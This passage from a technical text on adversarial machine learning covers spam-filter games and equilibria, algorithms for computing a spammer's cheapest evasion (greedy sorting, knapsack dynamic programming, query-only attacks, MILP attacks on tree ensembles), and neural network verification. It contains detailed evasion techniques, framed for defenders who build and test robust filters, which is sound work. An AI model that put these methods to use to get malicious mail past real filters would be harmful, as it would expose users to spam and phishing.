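- Each player's penalty is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount.
- Each player's set of options is closed, bounded and convex, so that anything between two options is also an option.

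The prize game doesn't meet these conditions. The defender can't choose a weight between −1.8 and −1.4, the spammer can't partly include "meeting" in an email, and the spammer's profit jumps when the score crosses zero. Word-based filters often have this problem because a word is either present or absent. A defender can avoid this by treating words as if they could be partly present. Brückner and colleagues expect the resulting filter to be more defensive than necessary, but less so than a worst-case filter.

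Their theorem requires three more conditions for the equilibrium to be unique. The two loss functions must have the same curvature at every score. The penalties must be strong enough in combination, which for logistic regression with equally important emails means δ·ρ ≥ 1. Either both players must give each email the same importance, or the penalty for changing one email must not depend on changes to the others.

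The condition on the penalties can be interpreted as requiring the filter to fit the training emails less closely when they are less like the emails that will arrive. If spammers face a small penalty for changing their emails, with ρ = 0.5, the defender needs a δ of at least 2, which keeps the weights small. If the penalty is large, with ρ = 8, a δ of 0.125 is enough.

An earlier version of this result, in Brückner and Scheffer's *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009), was wrong. They claimed to give conditions for a unique equilibrium, but their proof wrote a matrix as the sum of two others, showed that every eigenvalue of each had a positive real part, and concluded that the same was true of the sum, which does not follow in general. Kanzow, who joined them for the 2012 paper, noticed the error. The 2012 theorem replaces the earlier one.

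If several equilibria exist, the two sides may aim for different ones or settle together on a poor one. Brückner gives an example with three equilibria, one of which is worse for both players than another. Zero-sum games avoid both problems because any combination of the players' equilibrium choices is also an equilibrium, with the same payoffs.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In their 2012 experiments, Brückner and colleagues repeatedly drew 400 emails from a commercial provider's mail and ran two solvers from different random starting points. When the condition on the penalties held, the solvers always found the same filter. They still did when the product δ·ρ was a quarter of the required value. With larger violations, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria. The paper's text gives these violations as 8 and 16 times, but its figure legend gives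 them as 16 and 64 times, so it is unclear exactly how large a violation causes these problems.

Preparing for an equilibrium also makes a filter perform worse if the spammers don't play it. The same paper measures filters by their F-measure, which combines the share of flagged emails that are spam with the share of spam that the filter flags, and is 1 for a perfect filter. On the provider's mail, ordinary logistic regression scored 0.957 against unaltered emails and the equilibrium version scored 0.924. Against simulated senders who played the equilibrium, the ordinary filter fell to 0.912 and the equilibrium version scored 0.925. The defender therefore lost 0.033 in the first case and gained 0.013 in the second. The trade-off was much better on mail from public mailing lists, with a loss of 0.003 and a gain of 0.018.

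Dalvi and colleagues identify another case in which an equilibrium always exists. In this case, changing one input into another is either impossible or reduces the attacker's payoff by the same fixed amount. The defender can label each possible email separately, instead of choosing between two filters as in the prize game. They omit the proof, and calculating the equilibrium requires the exact probability of every possible email, which neither side has. They also object that an equilibrium strategy assumes an opponent who plays perfectly, and that standard game theory offers no guidance when the opponent doesn't.

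### Dalvi and colleagues' spam experiment

For these reasons, Dalvi and colleagues let each side respond to the other's last move, and mainly studied a single exchange. The defender trains a naive Bayes filter on unaltered mail. The attacker knows this filter exactly and assumes the defender does not expect an attack. For each email the filter flags, he finds the disguise that loses him the least and uses it if he would gain more than he loses. The defender can reproduce this calculation, and then builds a second filter for the mail the attacker will send.

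The second filter rests on a corrected estimate of how common each email is among spam. If A(x) is what the attacker sends in place of x, then

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over all originals x with A(x) = x′.

The sum has the same form as the one Naveiro and colleagues used in 2019, except that here each original either always or never turns into x′. If the old filter would catch an email and a spammer could easily disguise it, no spammer would send it as is, so it gets a probability of zero.

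They tested this in 2004 on two email collections. Ling-Spam contains 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages the list received. Email-Data contains 642 legitimate emails about conferences and jobs, and 789 spam emails. For cross-validation, they split each collection into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part.

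The attacker gained 20 for each spam message that got through and nothing otherwise. In one version, he lost 1 for each word he added to a message, so he could add up to 20 words before his losses exceeded his gain. In another, he lost 0.1 for each added character, which raised the limit to 200 characters. In the third, he could replace words with synonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and lost 1 for each replacement. The defender gained 1 for each correct label, lost 1 for each missed spam message, and lost 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate message blocked.

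These are the Ling-Spam counts for a cost of 10:

| What the spammer does | Naive Bayes: spam missed | Naive Bayes: legitimate blocked | Adversary-aware: spam missed | Adversary-aware: legitimate blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 94 | 2 | not tested | not tested |
| adds words | 481 | 2 | 93 | 0 |
| adds characters | 477 | 2 | 94 | 0 |
| swaps synonyms | 408 | 2 | 164 | 1 |

Adding words got all 481 spam messages past naive Bayes. The adversary-aware filter missed 93, about as many as naive Bayes had missed before spammers altered any messages. The counts are probably similar because a spammer has no reason to alter a message that already passes, so those messages show no sign of an attack.

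Synonyms helped the spammer less than added words did, because most words have few synonyms, and naive Bayes still caught 73 messages. But synonyms also made the disguised messages harder to recognise, so the adversary-aware filter missed 164, far more than with added words. It also blocked one legitimate message.

When the penalty for blocking a legitimate message was 1,000, both filters blocked mail less readily. The adversary-aware filter blocked no legitimate mail and missed 164 spam messages with added words and 229 with synonyms, while naive Bayes missed 481 and 414. On Email-Data, where more than half the messages were spam, naive Bayes under attack lost more from its mistakes than it gained from its correct labels.

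These results show how much a defender gains by moving last. The attacker responds to naive Bayes, the defender responds to the attacker, and the test ends before the attacker can look for the best disguise against the adversary-aware filter. The 93 missed messages are therefore weak evidence of how the filter would perform once the attacker knew about it. The malware detectors that Jurečková and colleagues retrained only once are a reason for caution on this point.

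Dalvi and colleagues did extend the game to further rounds, but they simplified the attacker's move. In each round, the attacker trains a naive Bayes model to imitate the defender's current filter and finds the best disguise against this imitation. The imitation performed about as well as the filter, and they take this as support for the shortcut. However, two filters can make the same number of mistakes and still have different weak points, so the best attack on one need not be the best on the other. Even in the repeated game, the attacker never responds optimally to the adversary-aware filter.

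The adversary-aware filter did better than naive Bayes in every round in which spammers added words to the Ling-Spam messages. But the game never converged, and the defender's average payoff alternated between two values. To see why, suppose that "meeting" and "invoice" both appear mainly in honest mail, and that "meeting" has the more negative weight.

1. Spammers add "meeting" to their emails.
2. The next model learns from this mail, in which "meeting" is common in spam, so the word no longer lowers the score. Spammers switch to "invoice".
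3. The following model learns from mail in which spam contains "invoice" but not "meeting". The weight of "meeting" is strongly negative again, and spammers go back to it.

In the experiment, this happened to whole groups of words at once. Each new model learned only from the latest round, so it retained nothing about the previous round's trick. Similarly, the prize game cycled because its defender went back to −1.8 as soon as the disguise disappeared from the mail.

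### The case for and against assuming the worst

A defender who assumes the worst avoids much of this trouble, because that defender does not need to know what the attacker gains by getting through, how he breaks ties or which equilibrium he has in mind. If the attacker makes only permitted changes, the defender's loss on the training emails cannot exceed the calculated maximum, whatever the attacker's aims. No other form of the game gives this guarantee without assumptions about those aims.

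Planning for the worst case risks over-defence, where the classifier loses accuracy by guarding against attacks that never come. In the prize game, a third possible weight for "meeting" is −1.2. The honest email then has a loss of 0.5 and the disguised spam 0.7, so the worst-case total is 1.2, the same as at −1.4. A defender who looks only at the worst case has no reason to prefer either weight. But a spammer who wants profit sends his original email in both cases, and the defender then loses 0.5 at −1.2 and only 0.3 at −1.4.

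Brückner and colleagues compared the two approaches on real email in 2012. Their worst-case filter was a support vector machine trained to withstand the removal of up to 25 words from each spam email. They trained all the filters on older emails and tested them on later ones from four collections. In 80 comparisons with the equilibrium version of logistic regression, the worst-case filter did significantly better 5 times and significantly worse 57 times. Against an ordinary support vector machine, it did significantly better 20 times and significantly worse 30 times.

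The comparison is somewhat unfair to the worst-case approach because the two models also allowed different changes. The worst-case attacker could only delete words, while the senders in the equilibrium model could also add them. On the provider's mail, they added about 22 words to the average spam email and removed about 31. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from limiting the worst-case attacker to deletions rather than from a wrong assumption about the attacker's aims. The equilibrium filters' advantage also shrank with more training emails, and they could take up to 150 times as long to train.

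The list of permitted changes matters most when the attacker's aims are exactly opposed to the defender's. Benfield and colleagues point out that, without limits, such an attacker can produce spam identical to legitimate mail. No filter could stop this spam, but it would not sell anything. Their limit on similarity removes many of these useless attacks without any assumption about profit. A defender who can't specify what the attacker wants can therefore make the worst case less extreme by working out what the attacker must keep.

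A large email provider can reasonably guess that spammers want profit, because most spam advertises something for sale and a campaign that earns nothing soon stops. A company that fears a single determined intruder has much less evidence of what that intruder wants, so it may have to plan for the worst case and accept more false alarms.

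## Computing the attacker's best response

After choosing the rules of the game, the defender needs an attack routine, O(w, xA). Training runs this routine many times, so one that takes an hour per email is of little use, however accurate. Depending on the classifier and the costs, the calculation may be a one-line formula, a sort, or a problem that no known algorithm always solves quickly.

### A linear score and continuous features

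The easiest case is a linear score, f(x) = w·x + b, with features that can take any value. Write d = x′ − xA for the attacker's change, which moves the score by w·d. If the cost of a change is its straight-line distance and the attacker has a budget B, he solves

minimise w·d subject to ‖d‖ ≤ B.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·d is at least −‖w‖·‖d‖, and therefore at least −B·‖w‖. It reaches that value when d has length B and points in exactly the opposite direction to w, so the best response is

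x′ = xA − B·w/‖w‖.

The score falls by B·‖w‖, so the attacker evades the filter if his budget B is at least f(xA)/‖w‖, the distance from his original input to the filter's boundary.

For the five-word filter, ‖w‖ is about 3.13. The prize email scores 3.5, so if words can be partly present, it lies 3.5/3.13 ≈ 1.12 from the boundary. The smallest change that reaches the boundary removes 0.71 of "prize", adds 0.64 of "meeting" and changes the other three words by smaller amounts.

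The attack is very different if the cost is the weighted sum of changes, Σ aᵢ·|dᵢ|, as in *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005). Changing feature i then lowers the score by |wᵢ|/aᵢ per unit of cost, so the attacker changes only the feature with the highest ratio. If features have limits, for example because a word that is already absent can't be removed, the attacker changes the best feature as far as possible and then moves on to the next. With equal costs, the sender of the prize email removes "prize" completely and adds 0.83 of "meeting", at a total cost of 1.83.

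The trade-off model, in which the attacker also gains from a lower score, is no harder. Its objective can be rewritten:

min(0, f(x′)) + c(x′, xA) = min( c(x′, xA), f(x′) + c(x′, xA) ).

The first term on the right is smallest when the attacker sends xA, at a cost of zero. He therefore only has to find the x′ that minimises f(x′) + c(x′, xA). He sends x′ if that minimum is negative and xA otherwise. With a cost of λ·‖d‖², the candidate is x′ = xA − w/(2λ).

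The routine of Li and colleagues omits the comparison with zero, so it can predict an evasion that isn't worth its cost. This can happen even when the score is convex, although they state that the routine is exact in that case. If λ = 1, the candidate for the prize email scores −1.4 and costs 2.45, for a total of about 1.05. The routine would return this candidate, although the spammer does better by changing nothing.

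### When every change costs the same

Words are usually either present or absent, so the attacker can't partly change one. If all changes count equally and the score is linear, he can still find the attack that needs the fewest changes. He ranks the possible changes by how much each lowers the score, then makes them in order, starting with the largest reduction, until the email passes.

Sorting gives an exact answer because no set of k changes can lower the score by more than the k most useful ones. If those fail, every other set of k fails too. For the prize email, sorting gives the pair found earlier, respelling "prize" and adding "meeting". Together they lower the score by 3.8, more than the 3.5 needed.

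In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues used this method to compute the best response of a spammer who adds words to an email, where each added word lowers the spammer's utility by a fixed amount. The computation took less than 5 milliseconds per email on average on the computers of the time.

### When costs differ

Removing the name of a product costs a spammer more than adding "thanks" at the end. When costs differ, taking the best-looking changes first can miss the attacker's best response. Suppose an email's score must fall from 3 to 0, and the attacker has three possible changes.

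| Change | Fall in score | Cost | Fall per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| b | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| c | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

A greedy routine first makes change a, which has the best ratio of score reduction to cost. The email is still flagged, so the routine adds change b, for a total cost of 3. But b alone lowers the score by 3, which is enough to get the email through, and costs only 2. If getting through is worth 2.5 to the attacker, his best response is to make only change b, for a net gain of 0.5. The greedy routine's total cost of 3 exceeds 2.5, so it wrongly outputs no attack.

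The greedy routine could finish by undoing any change the attack doesn't need. This would remove a and find the cheapest attack in this example, but it wouldn't always work. If the attacker also had a change d that lowered the score by 1 at a cost of 0.8, the routine would still pick a and b, then discard a, for a total cost of 2. The cheapest attack would be a and d, at 1.8.

The attacker is solving the knapsack problem, which is to pick the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. The items here are the changes he leaves out. An item's weight is the amount that change would lower the score, and its value is the cost he avoids by not making it. All three changes together lower the score by 6.5, and he needs to lower it by only 3, so the changes he leaves out can weigh up to 3.5. Leaving out a and c uses exactly 3.5 and saves a cost of 2.5, which is the most he can save.

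The knapsack problem is NP-hard. Checking every set works for three changes, which form only eight sets, but 50 possible changes form about 10¹⁵.

The threshold makes the best response difficult to compute. In the trade-off model, when the score is linear and the costs are additive, each change adds its cost minus the resulting fall in score to the total, regardless of the attacker's other changes. The attacker only has to make every change that lowers the score by more than its cost, then compare the total with zero. In the budget model, the attacker has to lower the score by a given amount, so whether one change is worth making depends on the others.

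### An exact method for unequal costs

Dalvi and colleagues write the budget problem as an integer program, a linear optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Let zᵢᵥ be 1 if the attacker changes feature i to the value v and 0 otherwise. Let cᵢᵥ be the cost of that change, gᵢᵥ the resulting fall in the score, and G the fall he needs. He solves

minimise Σ cᵢᵥ·zᵢᵥ

subject to Σ gᵢᵥ·zᵢᵥ ≥ G, and Σᵥ zᵢᵥ ≤ 1 for every feature i.

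The last condition stops the attacker from giving one feature two values at once. It matters when a feature is a position in the text and its possible values are synonyms, because the attacker can put only one word in each position.

They solve the program by dynamic programming, which builds the answer to a large problem from the answers to smaller ones. The routine first rounds all the falls to whole multiples of a small unit. Let M(i, r) be the lowest cost of making the score fall by at least r, using only the first i features. Then

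M(i, r) = min over v of [ M(i − 1, r − gᵢᵥ) + cᵢᵥ ],

where leaving feature i alone counts as an option with no fall and no cost. If r is zero or less, the cost is 0. If r is positive and there are no features left, the task is impossible and the cost is infinite.

Applied to changes a, b and c in units of 0.5, the recursion gives these costs:

| Changes considered | Cheapest fall of 0.5 to 2 | Cheapest fall of 2.5 or 3 |
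|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | impossible |
| a, b | 1 | 2 |
| a, b, c | 1 | 2 |

The answer is 2, the bottom right entry. The routine evaluated b without a because M(1, 0), the cost when nothing further is needed, is zero.

The running time is at most proportional to G, measured in units, times the total number of values that all the features can take. If the score must fall by 50, the unit is 0.01, and the features are 1,000 words that are each present or absent, the computation takes about 10 million steps. Each extra decimal place of precision multiplies the work by ten, so this is consistent with the hardness result. Rounding G up and every fall in score down guarantees that the disguise gets through, though its cost may be slightly above the minimum.

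Two shortcuts avoid much of the computation. The routine can stop immediately if the best ratio of fall in score to cost, multiplied by what the attacker gains from getting through, is less than G, because no attack can then be worth its cost. When several new values for one feature cost the same, the routine needs to keep only the one that lowers the score most.

In the 2004 experiments, finding the attack still took around 500 milliseconds per email when each added character had a cost, so that long words cost more than short ones. This was at least 100 times as long as with a fixed cost per word. Emails that the filter scored as very clearly spam took the longest.

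### Attackers who see only the filter's decisions

All these methods need the filter's weights, which Lowd and Meek's attacker doesn't know. He has one spam email that the filter blocks and one ordinary email that it delivers, and he can send test messages to an account of his own to see which ones arrive.

For words that are present or absent, he begins with the ordinary email and treats each word in which it differs from his spam as one change. He then repeats two steps for as long as the message still gets through:

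1. Undo a single change.
2. Replace two changes with one that he isn't yet using.

The sender of the prize email starts from "Are you free for a meeting?", which differs from his email in three ways: "prize" and "click" are missing, and "meeting" is added. Putting "click" back leaves a score of −0.3, so the message still passes. Undoing either of the other two changes gets it blocked, and no single change can replace both, so he stops with two changes, the minimum.

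Lowd and Meek prove that when all changes cost the same, the attacker's final message has at most twice the minimum number of changes. Suppose it had more, and compare it with an optimal message, one that gets through with the fewest changes. After the changes that the two share, the score must still fall by some amount U. The optimal message has m other changes, which together lower the score by at least U, so at least one of them lowers it by U/m or more. The attacker's message has more than 2m other changes, and all of them are necessary, because he would have undone any that weren't. So if he leaves one out, the rest lower the score by less than U. The rest include m separate pairs, so at least one pair lowers the score by less than U/m. If he replaced that pair with the best change from the optimal message, his message would still get through, with one fewer change. His second step would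 have found this replacement, so he can't have stopped.

Li and Vorobeychik say the method has the same guarantee when costs are unequal. The original proof covers only equal costs, and the method can fail when they are unequal. Both steps reduce the number of changes, but replacing two low-cost changes with one high-cost change may raise the total cost.

The factor of two arises because the attacker doesn't know the weights. An attacker who knew them could sort the changes and find the exact minimum. Learning the filter completely would be much harder. Lowd and Meek show that even deciding whether a given word can ever change the filter's decision is NP-complete, so no known method answers this question quickly for every linear filter.

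In their 2005 experiment, they trained two linear filters, one of them naive Bayes, on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages and attacked each 1,000 times with each of three word lists. Half of the successful attacks exceeded the minimum cost by no more than about 10% to 17%, depending on the filter and list, and the worst exceeded it by 50%. But the attacks needed many test messages. The median was between 9,000 and 261,000, and one attack needed almost 6.5 million. These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker never found a useful starting point, which made up 16% of those against naive Bayes and 28% of those against the other filter.

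For continuous features, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, found that an attacker can evade a filter without reconstructing it. Their simplest method works whenever the flagged inputs form a convex region and the cost is a weighted sum of the changes to each feature. The inputs within a given cost of xA then form a diamond, whose corners each differ from xA in only one feature. If the filter flags every corner, then by convexity it flags the whole diamond, so evasion must cost more. If any corner gets through, the attacker has found an attack at that cost. He narrows the range by testing costs between the highest that failed and the lowest that worked.

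With 1,000 features, the diamond has 2,000 corners. If the attacker knows the minimum cost to within a factor of 1,000 and wants to come within 1% of it, ten rounds are enough, using at most 20,000 test messages. A refined version needs fewer. If cost is measured by straight-line distance instead, the number of test messages can grow exponentially with the number of features.

### Searching one feature at a time

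When the score isn't linear, the effect of changing one feature can depend on changes to the others. Li and colleagues propose a search that works with almost any classifier, as long as it can evaluate the score. The search tries to minimize f(x′) + c(x′, xA), the objective from the trade-off model. At each step, it picks a feature at random and, holding the others fixed, gives it the value that lowers the objective most. If the feature is continuous, the search instead takes a small step in the direction that lowers the objective. It stops when the objective no longer improves, and returns xA if the result would still be flagged.

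If the score is convex and smooth and the features are continuous, this search always finds the minimum. Otherwise, it can stop before reaching it. Suppose a filter gives an email a score of 2 but subtracts 4 if the email contains both "invoice" and "attached", and each added word adds a penalty of 0.5 to the objective. The original email contains neither word, so its objective is 2. Adding one word raises the objective to 2.5, so a search that starts from the original stops immediately, even though adding both words would lower the objective to −1.

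The remedy is to start again from random inputs and keep the best result. Here a random start contains both words, one or neither. With both, the search is already at the best attack. With neither, it is stuck. With one, the outcome depends on which word the routine picks first: it will add the missing one or remove the one already there. Overall, a single run succeeds half the time. If q is the chance that one run finds the best attack, the chance that L independent runs all miss it is

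p_L = (1 − q)^L.

With q = 1/2, ten runs all fail less than once in a thousand attempts.

However, q can be tiny. Suppose the filter subtracts points only when ten particular words all appear, and subtracts enough to make adding all ten worthwhile. A run then succeeds only if it starts with all ten, or starts with nine and picks the missing one first. So q = 1/512, and the routine needs about 2,400 runs for a 99% chance of success. Each additional word the attack requires doubles the number of runs.

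Li and Vorobeychik acknowledge that restarts can be exponentially slow in general. In their tests, published in 2016 and 2018, p_L fell towards zero very quickly for both word-based and continuous features, so they needed few restarts. A defender with a different classifier has to measure again how quickly p_L falls. Even a small p_L matters when there are many attackers. If p_L is 1%, the routine gives a suboptimal response for about 50 of 5,000 malicious emails.

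### Ensembles of decision trees

Many detectors use hundreds of decision trees. Each tree applies yes-or-no tests to single features until it reaches an endpoint, called a leaf, which holds a number. The classifier's score is the sum of the numbers from all the trees. This score is flat almost everywhere and jumps when a test result changes, so an attacker can't use its slope to decide how to change an input.

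Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, prove that for a tree ensemble it is NP-complete to decide whether any input gets the opposite label, even if the attacker can change the input without limit. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into an ensemble with one tree for each condition. Each tree contributes 1 if the input meets its condition and a large negative number if not, so the score is positive only if the input meets every condition.

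They then find the smallest change that evades the classifier with a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), in which some variables must be whole numbers. For example, suppose a spam filter has two small trees. The first gives −1 to an email with fewer than 3 links. Otherwise, it gives 0.5 if the email contains "meeting" and 2 if it doesn't. The second tree gives −2 to an email with fewer than 1 link and 0.5 to any other. A spam email with 5 links and no "meeting" scores 2 + 0.5 = 2.5.

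The program has a predicate variable for each question, equal to 1 if the answer is yes: p₁ for fewer than 1 link, p₃ for fewer than 3 links and m for "meeting". It also has a leaf variable for each leaf, equal to 1 if the email ends up there. Call the leaves of the first tree A, B and C, with values −1, 0.5 and 2, and those of the second D and E, with values −2 and 0.5. If removing a link or adding "meeting" costs 1, the attacker solves

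minimise 3·p₃ + 2·p₁ + m

subject to

- p₁ ≤ p₃, because an email with fewer than 1 link also has fewer than 3;
- A + B + C = 1 and D + E = 1, so that the email reaches one leaf in each tree;
- p₃ = A, B ≤ m ≤ 1 − C and p₁ = D, so that the leaves match the answers;
- −A + 0.5B + 2C − 2D + 0.5E ≤ 0, so that the email gets through.

The minimum-cost solution sets p₃ to 1 and the other two answers to 0. The spammer removes three links, at a cost of 3, which lowers his score to −0.5.

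Without the constraint p₁ ≤ p₃, the solver would return a lower-cost but impossible email, with fewer than 1 link but not fewer than 3. It would reach leaves C and D, score 2 − 2 = 0 and evade the classifier at a supposed cost of 2. Similar constraints can rule out other impossible inputs, for example by requiring that exactly one of several mutually exclusive features is present.

The program's size grows in proportion to the ensemble's. Only the predicate variables must be explicitly restricted to whole numbers, because the constraints then force the leaf variables to 0 or 1. Solving the program can still take a very long time.

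Kantchelian and colleagues tested how easily an attacker could evade seven ordinary classifiers trained to tell a handwritten 2 from a 6. For 100 test images that every classifier labelled correctly, they measured the change needed for evasion in four ways: the number of changed pixels, the total change, the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and the largest change to any pixel. The tree ensembles were the easiest to evade by all four measures, although they misclassified only 0.20% to 0.25% of the full test set, about the same as the best of the other classifiers.

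The comparison wasn't quite even, because it used exact attacks on the trees and three other classifiers but only approximate ones on a neural network and a support vector machine with a curved boundary. The support vector machine appeared the hardest to evade, but some of its lead may come from the weaker attack. The finding about trees doesn't depend on this, because the trees also did worse than the other classifiers tested with exact attacks.

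They also built a faster, approximate routine that repeatedly changes whichever single feature moves the score most, until the label flips. To find that feature, the routine follows a partly specified input down each tree and abandons any branch that would require a second change, so it visits each question at most once. This avoids running the whole ensemble again for every possible change, which would be too slow with thousands of trees.

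When they used this routine to train a more robust ensemble of 1,000 deeper trees, the exact solver was still running after a day on a six-core computer. They had to use the best attack it could find in an hour when started from the fast routine's answer. The 2026 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* says that exact guarantees are practical at larger scales mainly for simple models such as shallow trees and small ensembles.

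### Neural networks

A neural network passes the features through layers of units. In a common design, each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z). The score has a slope almost everywhere, and software can compute it quickly even for large networks. Projected gradient methods use the slope to search for an attack:

x ← Π( x − η·∇f(x) ).

Here ∇f(x) is the direction in which the score rises fastest, η is the step size, and Π moves the result back to the nearest permitted input if the step goes too far. Researchers usually describe this as gradient ascent on the defender's loss, which rises as the score of a malicious input falls. For a linear score and a limit on straight-line distance, one sufficiently large step from xA gives the formula derived earlier. For a network, the search may stop at an input where every small permitted step raises the score, even though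 a better attack exists elsewhere, so failing to find an attack does not prove that none exists.

An exact method has to rule out every permitted input. A MILP can do this by describing each unit with a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If z always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the unit's output h satisfies

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

When a = 1, these constraints force h = z, and when a = 0, they force h = 0. If the lowest score the solver can reach is positive, no permitted change lets the attacker evade the classifier. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the equivalent test for networks with several classes, defining a network as robust at an input exactly when the optimal value of its program is below zero. In the worst case, each unit that might be either on or off doubles the number of combinations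 to check.

Leading tools now calculate a range for each unit over all permitted inputs instead of solving the whole program at once. They split the problem into cases only if the resulting range for the score includes zero. For example, if the score is f = 0.3 + max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5), with x between −1 and 1, then treating the units separately shows that the first is at least 0 and the second is at most 0.5. This means f is at least −0.2, which doesn't rule out an attack. Splitting x at 0 and 0.5 makes both units linear in each part, and the lowest score is then 0.3, which proves that no attack exists.

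According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, all the top tools in recent editions of the field's annual competition combine bounds and case-splitting in this way. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. The 2026 round again used standard hardware (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

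The size of network a tool can handle depends on what it has to prove. According to the 2026 survey, a recent method called SDP-CROWN handles networks with tens of thousands of units while giving tighter bounds. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) puts the upper limit higher, at a few million, and says that scaling beyond that remains a challenge. A tool can't necessarily settle every question about a network of either size. A larger budget for the attacker leaves more units undecided, which gives the tool more cases to check.

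The attacker's best response is hard to compute when the budget limits the number of changed features, even if that number is small. This is the budget closest to a limit on changed words. In the experiments of *FocusBranch* (2026), an attacker could change between 3 and 6 pixels of an image. A general MILP solver proved robustness for some simple networks but for none of the convolutional networks, a type designed for images. The paper's specialised case-splitting method proved robustness for some convolutional networks too, and was faster on average on the simple networks.

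An exact tool can also contain mistakes. *FocusBranch* reports that auto_LiRPA, a widely used verification library, classified some images as safe although other methods had found successful attacks on them within the same budget. The paper attributes these errors to the software rather than the mathematics behind it.

### Checking an attack routine

An approximate routine usually makes a classifier look more robust than it is, because it may miss attacks, and a weak routine misses more. Any attack it does find is real, provided that the input is permitted and passes the filter. The share of malicious inputs that it gets through is therefore a lower bound on the share that the best attacks would get through, and the cost of its attacks is an upper bound on the lowest possible cost.

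In the knapsack example, the original email scores 3, which gives a hinge loss of 0. The greedy routine finds no attack worth making, so the adversarial loss is also 0 and the email does not change the classifier during training. But the attacker's real best response lowers the score to 0, which evades the classifier and gives a loss of 1.

The most direct check is to compare the routine with an exact method on cases small enough to solve. With 20 possible changes, a computer can try all 1,048,576 sets. For larger linear filters, the exact method can be sorting when the changes have equal costs and dynamic programming when they don't. A MILP can handle small tree ensembles and networks. The defender should measure how often the routine misses a worthwhile attack when one exists, and how much more its attacks cost than the lowest-cost ones. Lowd and Meek got their figures from such a comparison,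 which they could make because they knew the weights hidden from their simulated attacker.

Small cases may be easier than the real ones, so the defender should also vary the number of restarts on the full problem. If 10 restarts get 40% of the spam through and 100 restarts get 55% through, the routine was too weak at 10 and may still be too weak at 100. If the figure stops rising, that is better evidence that the routine is strong enough, but not proof, since in the ten-word example a routine could easily go from 10 restarts to 50 without finding anything. Starting some runs from ordinary emails, as Lowd and Meek's attacker does, can help the search find combinations of words that random starts would almost never contain.

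The defender should also run every returned attack through the actual filter and recalculate its cost. This catches programming errors, rounding errors and impossible inputs such as the email with fewer than 1 link but not fewer than 3.

Even a perfect routine predicts only what the modelled attacker would do. Li and colleagues compared their computed attacks with data from an experiment in which people tried to get ten spam and phishing emails past a filter, and found that the people were much less successful. A defender who uses an exact routine may therefore overestimate the danger from hurried amateurs, but has less reason to expect mistakes from attackers who have their own software.

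## Solving the game as a single optimisation problem

For some classifiers and cost functions, a formula or a set of equations determines the attacker's best response. The defender can include the formula or equations in the training problem and solve it with a standard solver, without a separate attack routine.

### A distance budget and the hinge loss

The simplest case is the worst-case game with a linear score. The attacker can change each malicious input by any d with ‖d‖ ≤ B, where ‖d‖ is the size of the change, and he wants to make the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − f(xA) − w·d), as large as possible. He therefore makes w·d as low as he can. The most that a change of size 1 can move the score is the dual norm of w:

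‖w‖* = max of w·d over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ 1.

A change of size B can lower the score by B·‖w‖*, so the largest loss he can cause is

max(0, 1 − f(xA) + B·‖w‖*).

The dual norm depends on how the budget measures size. The prize email scores 3.5 under the five-word filter. If words can be partly present, a budget of 1 has these effects:

| The budget limits | Dual norm of w | Lowest score | Hinge loss |
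|---|---|---|---|
| the straight-line distance | length of w, 3.13 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| the sum of all changes | largest absolute weight, 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| the largest single change | sum of absolute weights, 6.5 | −3.0 | 4.0 |

In the second row, the attacker spends everything on removing "prize". In the third, he can change all five words at once.

The adversarial loss becomes

L_A(w) = Σ (benign i) max(0, 1 + f(xᵢ)) + Σ (malicious i) max(0, 1 − f(xᵢ) + B·‖w‖*) + δ·R(w).

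This function is convex if the penalty R is, so a solver can find its lowest point. In the first five-word example, the adversarial loss jumped when the weight of "meeting" passed −1.5, because the spammer gave up there. A worst-case attacker lowers the score as far as he can even if the filter still flags the email, so a small change in the weights changes the loss only slightly.

### What the formula says about regularisation

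The term B·‖w‖* resembles the penalty on large weights in ordinary training. The match becomes exact if all the emails share one budget, C. Suppose the attacker can alter any training email, honest or malicious, as long as the sizes of his changes add up to at most C. Spending an amount c on one email raises its loss by at most c·‖w‖*, and by exactly that much if the loss was already positive. He can do no better than to spend everything on one such email, so the defender minimises

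Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + C·‖w‖*,

which is ordinary regularised training. Huan Xu, Constantine Caramanis and Shie Mannor proved this equivalence in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2009) for training data that no linear classifier can separate perfectly, which guarantees that some email always has a positive loss. A penalty on the sum of absolute weights, for example, prepares the filter for an attacker who can shift every feature a little.

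A regularised filter doesn't necessarily resist spammers, because real spammers don't share a budget. If 1,000 of them can each make a change of size 1, together they can add up to 1,000·‖w‖* to the defender's loss, while a shared budget of 1 adds only ‖w‖*. Designers usually choose the strength of the penalty by testing on ordinary held-out mail, which doesn't show how much spammers can change their messages.

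Small weights alone don't protect a filter either. Halving b and all the weights of the five-word filter halves the prize email's score to 1.75 and the length of w to 1.57, so the email's distance from the boundary is still 1.12. The penalty makes evasion harder only if it changes the relative sizes of the weights, for instance by spreading them over more words.

### Deleted and added words

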